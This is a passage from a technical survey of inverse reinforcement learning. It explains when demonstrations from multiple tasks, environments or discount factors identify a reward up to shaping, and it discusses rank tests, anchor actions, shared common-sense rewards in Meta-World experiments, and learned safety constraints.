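In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) use the demonstration to interpret the instruction. In their experiments, a robot arm carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person, and the instruction may be only "stay away". They give a language model the instruction, the demonstrated path and the shortest path between the same two points, and ask it to explain the difference. If the demonstrated path bends around the laptop, the instruction becomes "stay away from the laptop". The language model recovered the intended instruction in 76.4%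 of cases. In the other 23.6%, the reward network could still train on a wrong label.

The instruction also helps to interpret the demonstration. A path that avoids the laptop may happen to pass close to the person, and a reward network cannot learn from a few examples which of the two matters. Hwang and colleagues use a language model to identify which parts of the state are relevant to the instruction, then penalise the reward network if its output changes when the irrelevant parts change. LC-RL needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match this method's performance.

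Like the requirement that the reward not depend on actions, this penalty adds an assumption about the reward, but this one comes from a language model's general knowledge and can be wrong. When Hwang and colleagues deleted the supposedly irrelevant parts of the state, the language model's mistakes hurt performance badly. The penalty was more robust because the demonstrations can outweigh it. Hwang and colleagues mainly measured how often the learned reward was higher for the better of two trajectories, which is a less demanding test than training a new policy in changed dynamics.

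### Pulling related rewards together

Even with perfect labels, there may be too few demonstrations of each task. In *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Adam Gleave and Oliver Habryka assume that the rewards of related tasks are similar. They fit each task's reward weights θ_c to its own demonstrations and add the penalty

(κ/2)‖θ_c − θ̄‖²,

where θ̄ is the average of the weights over all tasks and κ sets the strength. This is equivalent to assuming in advance that each task's weights come from a normal distribution centred on the average.

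They tested this on a 9 by 9 grid containing dirt, grass, lava, gold and silver. Expert A liked silver, expert B liked gold, and the other expert liked both. The method received 1,000 demonstrations from each of two experts and between 1 and 100 from the third, the target expert. Two demonstrations from the target expert were enough for a near-optimal policy in all five runs, whereas fitting the task separately took at least 50 even in the best run. Pooling all the demonstrations never produced a positive score for A or B. With no demonstrations from the target expert, every method failed on A and B, so similarity to other tasks was not enough. A penalty ten times stronger or weaker gave less reliable results when demonstrations were few.

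Gleave and Habryka then tried to extend the idea to neural networks, where similar weights do not guarantee similar rewards. They used meta-learning to find a starting point from which AIRL could adapt quickly to each task. This method failed on a simulated car that had to reach one of two flags, with the correct side changing between episodes, because AIRL itself could not learn the task reliably from 100 demonstrations. They also report that training a new policy on AIRL's reward failed from most random starting points, even when AIRL's own policy performed well. PEMIRL's later transfer results clearly improve on this.

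The penalty also narrows down the potentials, which the demonstrations don't constrain. With enough data, the demonstrations outweigh the penalty wherever they do constrain the reward, but the choice of potentials depends only on the penalty, which is lowest when the tasks' rewards are as similar as possible. If rewards may depend on actions, this reduces the free numbers from nK to n, because adding the same potential to every task changes neither the fit nor the penalty. For ten states and 20 tasks, the penalty fixes 190 of the 200 free numbers.

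The 190 can be wrong. In the two-state example, suppose the average of the two tasks' rewards is the same for both buttons and both states. The penalty then gives task 1 an extra reward of 0.4 for pressing "right" and 0.2 for being in R, but the true values are 0 and 1. After the buttons are swapped, a learner trained on this reward spends 43% of its time in R, compared with 62% under the true reward.

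In the grid experiment the reward depended only on the state, so less of the learned reward depended on the penalty. The penalty still determined how rewards compare across tasks, because it made the average reward over all states equal in every task. In the two-state example this sets b₁ = b₂, which makes success in task 1 worth as much as success in task 2, although neither expert's behaviour is evidence for this.

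## One reward seen in several environments: the rank test

Recording the same expert in a second environment can provide evidence that determines the potentials, which the similarity penalty sets by assumption. In the two-state example, the task 1 expert's behaviour with the normal buttons shows only that p + q/2 = 0.5, where p is the extra reward for pressing "right" and q is the extra reward for being in R. With the buttons swapped, "right" leads to L, and the log-odds of "right" over "left" become p − q/2. The task 1 expert then presses "right" 38% of the time, so p − q/2 = −0.5. The two equations have a single solution, p = 0 and q = 1, which is the true reward.

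The state-only test could not distinguish the task 1 expert from the earlier expert with p = 0.25 and q = 0.5. After the swap, the latter presses "right" 50% of the time, so the second environment reveals whether the expert cares about the buttons themselves.

### When two environments are different enough

A reward that fits one expert differs from the true reward by a shaping term. To fit the same expert in two environments, the difference must be a shaping term in both. Cao and colleagues turn this into a condition on the environments. Suppose two functions of the state, w₁ and w₂, satisfy

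w₁(s) − γ₁E₁[w₁(s')] = w₂(s) − γ₂E₂[w₂(s')]

for every state and action, where E₁ and E₂ average over the next state in each environment. The pair of environments is value-distinguishing if this is possible only when w₁ or w₂ is constant, in which case the other is constant too. Two soft-optimal experts in such a pair then determine their common reward up to a constant, even if it depends on actions. If their behaviour is inconsistent with any common reward, the equations have no solution.

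Rolland and colleagues note that this condition is hard to check as stated because it concerns all possible pairs of functions. They derive an equivalent test that a computer can run on the transition probabilities.

### Deriving the test

For each action a, let T₁(a) and T₂(a) be the n × n matrices of transition probabilities in the two environments, and let I be the identity matrix. Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues gives two formulas for the same reward:

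r(·,a) = λ log π₁(a|·) + (I − γ₁T₁(a))v₁,

r(·,a) = λ log π₂(a|·) + (I − γ₂T₂(a))v₂.

Setting them equal removes the reward:

(I − γ₁T₁(a))v₁ − (I − γ₂T₂(a))v₂ = λ log π₂(a|·) − λ log π₁(a|·).

The observer knows everything here except the 2n values in v₁ and v₂. Each action supplies n equations, so k actions supply nk. To see whether they determine the values, stack the blocks

[I − γ₁T₁(a), I − γ₂T₂(a)]

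for all actions into one matrix and compute its rank, which is the number of independent equations. (The minus sign in front of the second block does not affect the rank.)

The rank cannot reach 2n, because adding c to every reward raises v₁ by c/(1 − γ₁) and v₂ by c/(1 − γ₂), and all the equations still hold. Theorem 3 of Rolland and colleagues states that the two experts identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2n − 1. With a lower rank, the values can also change in ways that alter the reward by more than a constant. For three experts the required rank is 3n − 1, and each further expert adds n.

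For the normal and swapped buttons, the matrix is:

| Equation | v₁(L) | v₁(R) | v₂(L) | v₂(R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "left" in L | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| "left" in R | −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "right" in L | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| "right" in R | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

Subtracting the second row from the first gives (1, −1, 1, −1), and so does subtracting the fourth from the third. The rows satisfy no other linear relation, so the rank is 3, the required 2 × 2 − 1.

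The redundant equation is a check on the assumption that the experts share a reward. The equation holds only if the swap changes the log-odds of "right" by the same amount in L and in R. The earlier case of ten states and four actions has 40 equations, of which at most 19 can be independent, so there are at least 21 such checks.

Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random problems with 18 states and five actions, and the rank was the required 35 every time. They also used a grid of 100 squares in which a random move replaced the chosen one 20% of the time in one environment and 40% in the other. The true reward included penalties of 30, 20 and 10 for moving right, down and left, which a state-only reward could not have represented. The method recovered the true reward up to a constant.

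### Patient and impatient experts

The two experts can also share an environment if they discount the future differently. With the normal buttons, the log-odds of "right" are p + γq. Under the true reward of task 1, an expert with γ = 0.5 presses "right" 62% of the time and one with γ = 0.9 presses it 71%. If the experts cared only about the buttons, the two percentages would be equal.

A change in the reward fits both experts only if the function γ₁w₁ − γ₂w₂ has the same expected value at the next step whichever action the agent takes. Rolland and colleagues show that the reward is identified up to a constant exactly when only constant functions have this property. The same condition makes a state-only reward identifiable from one expert. A second discount factor can replace the assumption that the reward does not depend on actions, but it does not help where states are insufficiently linked.

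Cao and colleagues tested this on a random problem with ten states and five actions. Rewards fitted to one expert with a discount factor of 0.95 reproduced that expert's policy but were far from the true reward. After they added an expert with a discount factor of 0.25, the fit came close to the true reward, up to a constant, from all six random starting points. They also proved that two discount factors are enough in a one-dimensional control problem with linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and a quadratic reward.

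The observer has to know both discount factors. Suppose the patient expert has γ = 0.9 but the observer believes it is 0.7. The equations become p + 0.5q = 0.5 and p + 0.7q = 0.9, which give p = −0.5 and q = 2. This reward fits both experts under the wrong belief, but a learner trained on it with γ = 0.5 overshoots after the swap, spending 82% of its time in R. Discount factors are harder to observe than dynamics, so comparing experts with different discount factors is probably a less reliable way to identify the reward in practice than changing the environment.

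A deadline provides similar variation within a single environment. Suppose the task 1 expert has a fixed number of presses and nothing after the last one counts. The last press cannot earn reward for the state it leads to, so its log-odds are p, and the expert presses "right" 50% of the time. On the press before, the log-odds are p + q/2, and the expert presses "right" 62% of the time. Cao and colleagues give general conditions under which such behaviour identifies the reward up to a constant. The observer must know the reward at the end of the episode, and the reward for each step must not depend on the time.

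### Nearly identical environments

Passing the rank test does not guarantee a good estimate from limited data. Suppose that the buttons in the second environment lead to the other state 5% of the time, instead of being swapped. The log-odds of "right" are then p + 0.45q, compared with p + 0.5q in the first environment. The rank is still 3, but the observer must divide the difference between the two log-odds by 0.05 to find q, so an error of 0.01 in one of them becomes an error of 0.2 in q. With swapped buttons, the same error changes q by only 0.01.

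The second-smallest singular value σ of the stacked matrix measures this sensitivity. (The smallest is always zero because of the free constant.) The value of σ is 1 for the swapped buttons and about 0.045 for the unreliable ones. Cao and colleagues recommend comparing σ with the largest singular value, because if the largest is many times σ, small errors in the estimated policies and dynamics can cause large errors in the reward.

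Estimated dynamics can also make the rank test pass when it should fail. If two environments are identical, sampling errors will still make their estimated transition matrices differ slightly, and the rank may rise to 2n − 1. Rolland and colleagues therefore replace the rank with a margin. If every estimated matrix is within ε of the true one in spectral norm, the true environments pass whenever the estimated σ satisfies

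σ > ε√(2k) max(γ₁, γ₂).

In the two-state example the factor multiplying ε is 1, so an estimated σ of 0.045 is convincing only if ε is below 0.045. The error ε shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples. For 100 states, four actions, ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, their bound requires about 4.5 million sampled transitions per action.

### A task label is a variable the agent cannot influence

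Corollary 6 of Rolland and colleagues shows that if the state contains an exogenous variable, demonstrations from any number of experts in different environments are not enough to identify the reward, even up to a constant. An exogenous variable is a part of the state whose next value depends only on its current value, not on the agent's actions or the rest of the state. Weather and stock prices are typical examples.

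Rolland and colleagues prove this by finding an extra solution to the stacked equations, but it can also be shown directly. Let e be the exogenous variable and add any function b(e) to the reward. The agent collects b(e) at every step, and nothing it does affects the total it receives from b(e). In any town, a shopkeeper who enjoys sunny days behaves the same as one who doesn't, as long as the weather affects both businesses in the same way. The three-state loop from the discussion of adversarial IRL has the same problem, because the agent returns to S on every second step whatever it does.

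A fixed task label fits the definition because its value never changes. With two labels, the two-state example has four labelled states, so the test requires a rank of 2 × 4 − 1 = 7. Each equation contains values from only one task, and each task's equations have rank 3, so the total rank is 6. The remaining degree of freedom is the difference b₁ − b₂ between the tasks' constants, and adding environments cannot determine it.

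In general, with K tasks of n states each, the rank is at most K(2n − 1), which is K − 1 less than required. For 20 tasks of ten states each, the maximum is 380 and the required rank is 399. The second environment still reduces the free numbers from 200 to 20, without assuming that the reward depends only on the state.

These figures assume that the expert performs every task in both environments. Recording 20 tasks in 20 different kitchens, one task per kitchen, does not help, because each reward still appears under only one set of dynamics. Changing the label at random during an episode does not reveal the constants either, because the agent still does not control the label. The expert has to be able to choose the task, as in the earlier example where it chooses between tasks before an episode.

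### Predicting behaviour in a third environment

It is possible to predict what an expert would do in a new environment without identifying the reward, as long as every reward that fits the observed experts gives an optimal policy there. Theorem 11 of Rolland and colleagues tests for this by adding a third environment to the equations, which adds n unknown values, v₃. If the rank rises by exactly n, observing an expert in the third environment would add no information about the reward, so the first two environments determine that expert's behaviour. If the rank rises by more, some reward that fits the first two experts gives a suboptimal policy in the third environment.

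The labelled two-state example passes the rank test. If the buttons in the third environment work 80% of the time, the rank rises from 6 to 10, which matches the four labelled states. The unknown difference between b₁ and b₂ therefore does no harm when we train a policy for either task.

Rolland and colleagues tested this on a grid with wind, which pushes the agent one extra square in a random direction. The wind direction is part of the state and is exogenous, so the reward is not identifiable. Demonstrations from four experts, each experiencing a different wind distribution, were still enough to train an optimal policy for a new distribution, and more experts did not help. They conjecture that the number of experts needed depends on the number of wind directions, which is four here. That seems plausible, because any distribution over four directions is a weighted combination of four linearly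 independent distributions.

Their other example models a firm choosing how much to invest, given its capital and a random productivity level. With 400 states and two environments that differ in how volatile productivity is, the rank was 552 instead of the required 799. This leaves 248 free numbers, 20 of them because productivity is exogenous. Others arise because capital follows the same law in both environments, so a potential that depends only on capital gives the same shaping term in both. The test for a third, much more volatile environment still passed, and the learned reward gave the right policy there.

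Behaviour under two discount factors is sometimes enough to predict behaviour under any third. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments where one action commutes with all the others, meaning that taking it before or after another action does not change where the agent is likely to end up. They also give a three-state environment without this property where the prediction fails. Moves on a grid commute except at the edges, but the prediction still worked on a grid.

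### Restricting the reward to known features

For the investment model, Rolland and colleagues also tried assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of three known features: the firm's output, its remaining capital and its investment. The unknowns are then the 800 values and three weights. The extended matrix had rank 803, so the data determined all of them, and the method recovered the true weights of 1, 1 and −1 exactly.

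The reward had no free constant because no weighted sum of these features is constant. If some weighted sum were constant, the theorem would guarantee recovery only up to a constant. The exact result therefore depends on the choice of features as well as on the firm's behaviour. Likewise, leaving a constant out of every labelled task's features puts all the rewards on one scale, but we cannot confirm from the demonstrations that the scale is right.

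### Choosing the environments

The rank test works only if the expert's action probabilities reflect how strong its preferences are. Rolland and colleagues show that the test also holds when another strongly convex function replaces entropy in the expert's objective, but not for an expert who always takes a best action. For such an expert, the observer needs more environments.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the observer choose the environments. They consider rewards that depend only on the state, and first suppose the observer can create any dynamics. The observer pairs up the states and gives the agent two actions, staying put or moving to the other state in the pair. The agent's choice reveals which state has the higher reward. Repeating this with the higher-reward state from each pair finds the best state overall,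 and a similar procedure finds the worst.

In every other state, the observer then offers the agent a choice between staying there forever and taking a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. The value of α at which the agent is indifferent gives the state's reward on a scale from worst to best. A binary search finds this value for all states at once. For 100 states and a precision of 1%, the procedure takes about 21 environments: seven to find the best state, seven to find the worst and seven for the search.

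In practice, an observer can usually change only some features of the environment. Amin and Singh simulated an agent in a 10 by 10 maze where the observer could only place walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. Their greedy algorithm chose each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible in the worst case. After 25 mazes, the largest error in any square's reward averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random. With a single maze, the error was above 5 even for the best combination of maze and settings.

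The reward is then known up to an additive constant and a positive scale. The scale is unknown because doubling the reward does not change which action is best. With K labelled tasks, two numbers per task remain undetermined. The observer cannot compare the strength of preferences across tasks, though they could if the experts were soft-optimal with a common temperature.

### Anchor actions

The anchor actions that econometricians use remove the constants as well. With labelled tasks, the observer has to know the reward g(s,c) of the anchor a₀ in every state and task, and the earlier equation for the values becomes

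v(s,c) = g(s,c) + γE[v(s',c)] − λ log π(a₀|s,c),

with the expectation taken under a₀. This fixes all nK free numbers, and putting v back into Theorem 1 gives the reward of every other action exactly, so a single environment is enough.

In task 1 of the two-state example, suppose the observer knows that pressing "left" gives 0 in L and 1 in R. The equations become v(L) = 0.5v(L) + 0.974 and v(R) = 1 + 0.5v(L) + 0.974. Solving them gives the true values, v(L) = 1.948 and v(R) = 2.948. The reward for pressing "right" in L is then −0.474 + 1.948 − 0.5 × 2.948 = 0, which matches the true reward.

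However, the observer must know these rewards in advance and cannot detect a mistake in them from the demonstrations. If the anchor's assumed reward is wrong by the same amount throughout a task, every reward recovered for that task is wrong by that amount. This doesn't affect policies within the task, but it does affect comparisons with other tasks. Doing nothing is a common choice of anchor, but its reward may differ between tasks. For a household robot, doing nothing may be worse when a visitor is at the door than when there are dishes in the sink.

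The observer also needs to know the temperature and have enough data on the anchor action. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* compares two methods on simulated data. DeepPQR learns part of its solution only from the steps where the expert took the anchor action, while GenPQR uses all steps. With 200 recordings, in which the expert took the anchor action 16% of the time, the mean squared error of the reward was 2.60 for DeepPQR and 0.91 for GenPQR. With 2,500 recordings, in which the expert took it 25% of the time, the errors were 0.70 for DeepPQR and 0.60 for GenPQR. When the number of actions rose to 40, which made the anchor action rarer, DeepPQR's error exceeded 4 and GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

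Measured outcomes can replace the anchor. The same paper adds a separate dataset of states and noisy rewards, without actions. This dataset gives the average reward in each state under the expert's policy, which is enough to determine v. With 20 actions and 5,000 such recordings, GenPQR's error was 0.21, compared with 0.44 using the anchor. For labelled tasks, the outcomes would have to be on the same scale in every task.

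The observer needs far fewer known rewards if they also have demonstrations from a second environment. If the expert has performed each task in two sufficiently different environments, each task's rewards are determined up to a single constant, and one known reward per task fixes that constant. For ten states and 20 tasks, the observer then needs 20 known rewards instead of 200, and can use any others they know as checks.

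## Meta-World robots: separating a shared reward from known task rewards

A researcher who has no anchor action may still know part of the reward in every task. Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, give the example of a household robot that mops floors and throws out rubbish. A vision model can check whether the job is done, so the reward for the goal is easy to write. It is much harder to write down how the robot should behave along the way, such as handling delicate objects with care and closing cupboard doors. They call this second part the common-sense reward and assume that it is the same in every task. The full reward is then a sum:

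r(s,a,c) = r_task(s,a,c) + r_shared(s,a).

Their method takes the first part as known and learns the second from demonstrations.

### Why one part has to be known

If the shared reward and the task rewards are both unknown, the split between them is arbitrary. Adding any function u of the state and action to the shared reward and subtracting it from every task reward leaves each task's total reward unchanged, so no expert would behave differently in any environment. With ten states and four actions, this leaves 40 numbers free even for an observer who knows the total reward of every task. For 20 tasks, shaping leaves another 200 free.

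A convention can determine how to divide the reward between shared and task-specific parts, for example by defining the shared reward as the average over all tasks. But that average depends on which tasks the researcher happened to record. If most of them reward the robot for being in the kitchen, the shared reward will too.

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) infers both a shared part of the reward and each expert's preferences by restricting their form. The shared part is a set of forbidden states, and the preferences are weights on known types of terrain. The paper tests this on a 6 by 6 grid with 20 unlabelled trajectories, half from an expert who likes grass and half from one who likes rocks. The method correctly marked the water squares as forbidden, but it also marked several ordinary squares that neither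 expert had visited. The restriction doesn't fully settle the split, because water is also a terrain type, and a large negative weight on it for both experts would explain the trajectories almost equally well.

### Learning the shared part

Glazer and colleagues adapt the discriminator from adversarial IRL. Each task has its own policy, but a single network f serves all of them:

D(s,a,s',c) = exp(f(s,a,s') + r_task) / (exp(f(s,a,s') + r_task) + π(a|s,c)).

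The discriminator already contains the known task reward, so f only has to account for the rest of the expert's behavior. Comparing odds as before shows that, for a single task, f equals the expert's log-probability, log π_E, minus r_task once the learner matches the expert.

This subtraction works only if the task reward is on the right scale. The discriminator assumes a temperature of 1. If the expert's temperature is 0.5, its log-probabilities correspond to twice the true total reward. Subtracting the task reward once then leaves twice the shared reward plus the task reward.

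Early in training, f is close to random and distracts the policy from its task. Glazer and colleagues therefore train the policy on

r_task + (r_task/R_max) f,

where R_max is the largest possible task reward. The learned part counts for little until the policy does well at the task. The discriminator does not use this weighting, and an agent trained later on the finished reward receives the plain sum r_task + f.

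The experiments use Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm does jobs such as closing a drawer or pressing a button. All tasks share the same robot, actions and format of observations. Meta-World has no common-sense rewards, so Glazer and colleagues designed two:

- Target speed: the reward falls as the speed of the arm's tip moves away from 0.8.
- Target action size: the reward falls as the sum of the absolute values of the motor commands moves away from 3.

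Neither depends on the task, so both should be easy to transfer. The second depends only on the action, so a state-only reward could not represent it. The network f therefore takes the action as input, so the guarantee for state-only rewards does not apply.

### One task, several targets, several tasks

In the first experiment, Glazer and colleagues recorded 60,000 trajectories of an expert reaching for a point behind a wall. The learner picked up the target speed or action size during adversarial training. The researchers then used the final learned reward to train a new agent from scratch, with the same task and target. The new agent completed the task every time but did not adopt the shared behaviour. In the speed experiment, the correlation between the learned and true shared rewards was only 0.18. New agents failed in the same way on closing a drawer and pressing a button.

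The second experiment used five targets for a single task, such as five positions of the drawer, with 10,000 trajectories for each. Glazer and colleagues repeated it for five tasks. On new targets for the same task, new agents reached 82–93% of the target speed and 90–92% of the target action size. On other tasks, they reached only 20–50% of the target speed and 43–63% of the target action size, averaging 33% and 56%. An agent trained without a shared reward reached 40% and 52% on the test task of the third experiment. The comparison is rough because the test tasks differ, but it suggests that the learned reward was almost useless outside its own task.

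The third experiment combined six tasks with five targets each and tested the reward on a task outside the training set:

| Agent on the unseen task | Speed | Success in speed test | Action size | Success in action test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, with the true shared reward | 0.81 | 100% | 2.95 | 100% |
| New agent, with the learned shared reward | 0.69 | 98.9% | 2.75 | 99.9% |
| New agent, with the task reward only | 0.32 | 100% | 1.57 | 100% |
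| Multi-task adversarial IRL, without the split | 0.11 | 67.5% | 1.30 | 63.5% |

The learned reward closed about three quarters of the gap in speed between the expert and an agent with no shared reward, and slightly more of the gap in action size. Its correlation with the true shared reward was 0.88 for speed and 0.81 for action size.

The baseline in the last row learned the whole reward of each task and did badly, even though it also received demonstrations of the test task. Glazer and colleagues take this as evidence for splitting the reward. But the baseline wasn't given the known task rewards, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the split from the benefit of knowing those rewards.

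### What a second task adds in theory

It is tempting to conclude that further tasks narrow down the shared reward because it has to fit all of them. For soft-optimal experts with the same dynamics and unlimited data that cover every state, this is wrong. By Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues, the demonstrations of a task determine its total reward up to a shaping term. Subtracting the known task reward leaves that term untouched, so the shared rewards that fit the task are

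r_shared(s,a) = r*(s,a) + w(s) − γE[w(s')],

where r* is the true shared reward and w is any function of the state. Nothing on the right depends on the task, so this set is the same for every task. With ten states, a hundred tasks leave the same ten numbers free as one task does.

In the two-state example, suppose both experts get 0.25 for pressing "right", in addition to their task rewards. Let p and q be the shared extra rewards for pressing "right" and for being in R. The task 1 expert has log-odds of 0.75 for "right" and presses it 68% of the time. Subtracting the 0.5 that comes from the known task reward gives p + q/2 = 0.25. The task 2 expert has log-odds of −0.25 and presses "right" 44% of the time. Subtracting −0.5 gives p + q/2 = 0.25 again.

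The second task does provide a check, because the two equations will usually be inconsistent if the known task rewards are wrong or the experts do not share a reward. With ten states and four actions, each task after the first adds 30 of these checks.

The same derivation shows that one task should be enough to predict the expert's behaviour in any other task with a known reward and the same dynamics. Every shared reward that fits the first task differs from the true one only by shaping, which does not change the policy. This ambiguity therefore cannot explain why, in the first experiment, a new agent failed on the same task and target from which its reward was learned.

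### Where the gain could come from

Something in the training must have gone wrong in that experiment. One possible cause is that f is accurate only in states that the expert or the recent learners visited, whereas a new agent begins by moving at random. Another possible cause is the weighting by r_task/R_max. Where the task reward is half its maximum, the original learner received only half of f, but a new agent receives all of it. The temperature may also have been wrong. All the policies were trained with soft actor-critic, the algorithm that Zhang and colleagues linked to poor transfer.

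Shaping can still explain the low correlation. With a single task, a perfectly trained f equals the shared reward plus γV(s') − V(s), where V is the value function for the whole task. In the two-state example, f for task 1 is:

| | "right" | "left" |
|---|---|---|
| In L | −0.39 | −1.14 |
| In R | −1.39 | −2.14 |

The true shared reward is 0.25 for "right" and 0 for "left" in both states. The learned values exaggerate the difference between the buttons and add a false difference between the states.

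With several tasks, a single f cannot equal the shared reward plus every task's shaping term, because the value functions differ, so the learned f is a compromise. In the example, the plain average over tasks 1 and 2 is −1.11 for "right" and −1.36 for "left" in both states, which is the true shared reward minus a constant. The two value functions have opposite slopes, so their average is flat and the shaping disappears. The actual optimum would differ slightly from the plain average, because the discriminator gives more weight to a task where that task's samples are more common.

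This may be much of what happened in Meta-World. Five positions of one drawer produce similar value functions, so their average would still favour approaching the drawer. Six different tasks require the arm to move in more directions. Glazer and colleagues describe the benefit as avoiding task-specific behaviour and spurious correlations, which fits this explanation. But the result depends on the choice of tasks. If every recorded task started on the left and finished on the right, the average value would still increase from left to right, and the demonstrations would not reveal the error.

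More tasks also cover more states. Tran and colleagues tested the effect of coverage in their low-rank model, where each task's preferences are a weighted sum of a few patterns. In selected states, they deleted observations from the tasks that contributed most to one pattern. In matched control states, they deleted the same number of observations without targeting that pattern. The targeted deletions caused more error than the control deletions, and the difference grew with the number of deletions and appeared mainly in the targeted pattern. In their recommender system, changes to the environment pushed simulated users into states missing from their own recordings. The low-rank method's performance stayed roughly level, while two methods that fitted each user separately lost about 17 percentage points for every extra 10% of time in such states.

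Differing dynamics could also have contributed. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on the result that demonstrations under sufficiently different dynamics make rewards transferable. In Meta-World, the same movement may slide a drawer in one task and touch nothing in another. But apart from collisions, the arm itself moves the same way in every task, so a potential that depends only on the arm's position could remain in the inferred reward however many tasks there are.

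The experiments do not separate these explanations. The second experiment used 50,000 trajectories, fewer than the first, so the improvement on new targets did not come from more data. The third used 30 combinations of task and target with 10,000 demonstrations each, so the amount and variety of data increased together. A useful control would be 30 targets for a single task with the same total number of demonstrations.

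### Experts who always take the best action

The derivation relies on the exact action probabilities of a soft-optimal expert. If the expert instead always takes the best action, its choices reveal only which option is better, and new tasks do add information about the reward.

In the two-state example, let x be the shared preference for pressing "right", which is p + q/2 = 0.25. A strictly optimal expert presses "right" in task 1, where the task adds 0.5 to the preference, so x must be above −0.5. The expert presses "left" in task 2, so x must be below 0.5. Suppose a third task gives 0.4 more for L than for R, which adds −0.2 to the preference. The expert still presses "right", so x must be above 0.2. Further tasks can narrow the range around 0.25, whereas a soft-optimal expert's behaviour in the first task is enough to determine x. As long as the buttons stay the same, neither expert's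 behaviour shows how x divides into p and q.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies this setting for rewards that depend only on the state. A person's reward in each task is a known task reward plus an unknown part θ that is the same in every task. The paper's example is a self-driving car that gets a task reward for parking but must also leave room for the neighbouring cars.

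If the agent can choose the tasks, it can find θ by a binary search over all states at once. Amin and Singh's earlier method works the same way but changes the environment instead of the task rewards. In every state except one reference state, the person can stay forever or move to the reference state, where the reward is zero. The person stays if θ plus the task reward is positive. If θ is known to lie between −1 and 1, ten demonstrations narrow it to an interval of width about 0.002 in every state, however many states there are.

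Usually the agent cannot choose its tasks. Amin and colleagues then let an adversary choose both the dynamics and the task rewards. In each task the agent proposes a policy, and the person gives a demonstration only if the policy is more than ε worse than the best one, which counts as a mistake. The agent keeps an ellipsoid of candidate values for θ and acts as if the centre were correct. Each mistake rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the agent replaces the rest with the smallest ellipsoid that contains it. The total number of mistakes is at most

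2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε),

where d is the number of states minus one. With ten states and ε = 0.1, the limit is 861 mistakes over any number of tasks. No algorithm can avoid a number of mistakes proportional to d log(1/ε) in the worst case.

A limit on the number of mistakes is a weaker guarantee than learning θ. If the same task keeps coming up, the agent can copy the first demonstration and make no more mistakes, without learning anything more about the reward. It may then make a mistake on the first unfamiliar task.

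If the dynamics never change, even freely chosen task rewards may not be enough to identify θ. Amin and colleagues show that part of θ can be undetectable if some function of the state adds the same expected total under every policy. The three-state loop from the discussion of adversarial IRL has such a part, which can't be detected with any known task reward.

The Meta-World experts are probably in between. Soft actor-critic produces soft-optimal experts in principle, but at a low temperature they rarely take poor actions. At a temperature of 0.05, an action worth 1 less than the best action is about 500 million times less likely to be chosen. The demonstrations therefore show little more than which action is best. In practice, extra tasks may add information that a single task could provide only with an impossible amount of data.

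### Shared safety constraints

A shared reward can also take the form of a constraint, such as never breaking a plate. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) assumes that each task has a known cost. Any trajectory with a lower cost than the expert's must then be unsafe. Each new task gives low cost to different trajectories, and so provides new examples of what is forbidden.

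*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a game for neural networks. Each task has its own policy, which maximises the known task reward under the current constraint. The constraint then changes to penalise whatever these policies do that the experts avoid. With a single task, the easiest solution is to forbid everything the expert did not do, including harmless behaviour.

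They tested this on a simulated ant in a maze with ten combinations of start and goal. The ant could pass through walls but received a penalty for each step inside one, and the constraint network had to learn where the walls were. On a map of 100 cells, a network trained on one task added 15 walls that did not exist. Averaging the constraints from ten separate networks gave 16 false walls, whereas one network trained on all ten tasks reproduced the map exactly. Coverage seems to be the main reason, because an expert that walks through a cell in one task shows that the cell is safe in all of them. Averaging doesn't preserve this information, since each network has already marked as walls most of the places its own expert never went.

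Kim and colleagues also give demanding conditions for identifying the constraint exactly. With ten states and four actions, they require 40 different optimal experts, none of whose behaviour is a mixture of the others' and each of whom could earn a higher reward without the constraint. Kim and colleagues consider exact identification too strict a goal for realistic problems. If new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks, a learned constraint can be safe on average without being correct everywhere. The number of training tasks they need for this grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes four times as many.

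The additive model can also fail for constraints. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves that a single shared penalty may be unable to explain two experts who obey the same constraint, even if their task rewards are known. Suppose a delivery robot may spend at most one minute a day on a fragile floor. If the shortcut across it is very valuable in one task, only a large penalty will keep the robot within the limit. In another task where the shortcut saves little, the same penalty would keep the robot off the floor altogether, although the expert uses its full minute. Kim and colleagues avoid the problem by scaling the constraint separately for each task. Lindner and colleagues use neither penalties nor task rewards. They guarantee safety by allowing only behaviour whose average features are a mixture of those in the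 safe demonstrations, but Kim and colleagues object that the learner may then do very badly on a new task.

The additive model has an advantage for mild preferences. As Glazer and colleagues point out, a strict ban cannot represent the idea that a robot should save energy when it can but may use it when necessary.

Like an advantage, a learned constraint depends on the dynamics. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove that this kind of learning finds the states from which failure is inevitable, which may be a larger set than the failures. A car that cannot turn sharply must avoid a wide area around a tree, and the method treats that whole area as forbidden. A more agile car that learned from its demonstrations would be too cautious. The proof for a single task assumes that the expert covers every safe state. With more tasks,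 the demonstrations can cover those states together, but the learned set stays the same. This matches the result for soft-optimal experts, where extra tasks with the same dynamics help only by making up for incomplete data.

### Rewards with few changes or few features

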